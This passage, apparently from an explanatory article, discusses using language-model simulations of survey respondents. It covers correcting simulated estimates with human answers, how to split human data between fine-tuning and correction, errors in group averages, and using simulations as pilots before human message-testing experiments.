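Most of the large fall in error comes from using human answers. An ordinary average of 100 randomly chosen people also has no systematic error. The best λ averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain human averages. Adding the simulation accounts for the gain of 1% to 14%, which shrank as the researchers used more human answers. At λ = 1, the estimates would have been more accurate without the simulated answers.

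Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its results. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using the same answers for both would invalidate the correction, because the model would look more accurate on those people than on others.

Correcting the overall average doesn't necessarily correct the group averages. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers on diet to match the corrected average, the error fell in six of seven groups, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher who needs accurate group averages should correct each group with human answers from that group, which requires more human data.

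The gains may grow as models improve, but the inconsistency of people's answers limits how much. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman explains that the same methods work better when models label texts, since human labels usually contain less noise than survey answers. Once researchers have enough human answers for a stable correction, they also have to decide whether the extra work is worthwhile. A 13% larger effective sample could save a lot of money in an expensive health trial, but in a cheap online survey it is easier to recruit 13% more people.

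The correction also can't replace a missing human sample. It requires human answers to the same question, under the same condition, from people who represent the population. The city can therefore use it to make its estimates more precise for the four messages it has tested, but not for a fifth, untested message.

### Simulation as a pilot

For messages that no one has seen yet, researchers can still use a simulation as a pilot before a human experiment. The relevant comparison is with a small human pilot, which is also unreliable. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for individual changes and 1 point for the messages' true effects. A simulation whose predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.47, GPT-4's uncorrected figure for survey megastudies, ranks messages about as well as a human pilot with 28 people per message. For 16 messages, that saves about 450 participants. If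 the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same simulation only matches a pilot with seven people per message, because human pilots detect larger differences more easily.

Hullman and colleagues also suggest using a model to generate datasets with different effect sizes and amounts of variation, then checking whether the planned analysis works on them. This doesn't require the model to simulate people accurately.

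A pilot can also provide the evidence about simulations that small validations lack. Hullman and colleagues recommend that laboratories routinely publish their simulated rankings next to the final human results. Those comparisons are more informative if the human experiment includes a few messages that the simulation ranked low. If researchers test only the top four of 16 messages, they can't find out whether any of the other 12 works, and their correlation covers only four similar groups.
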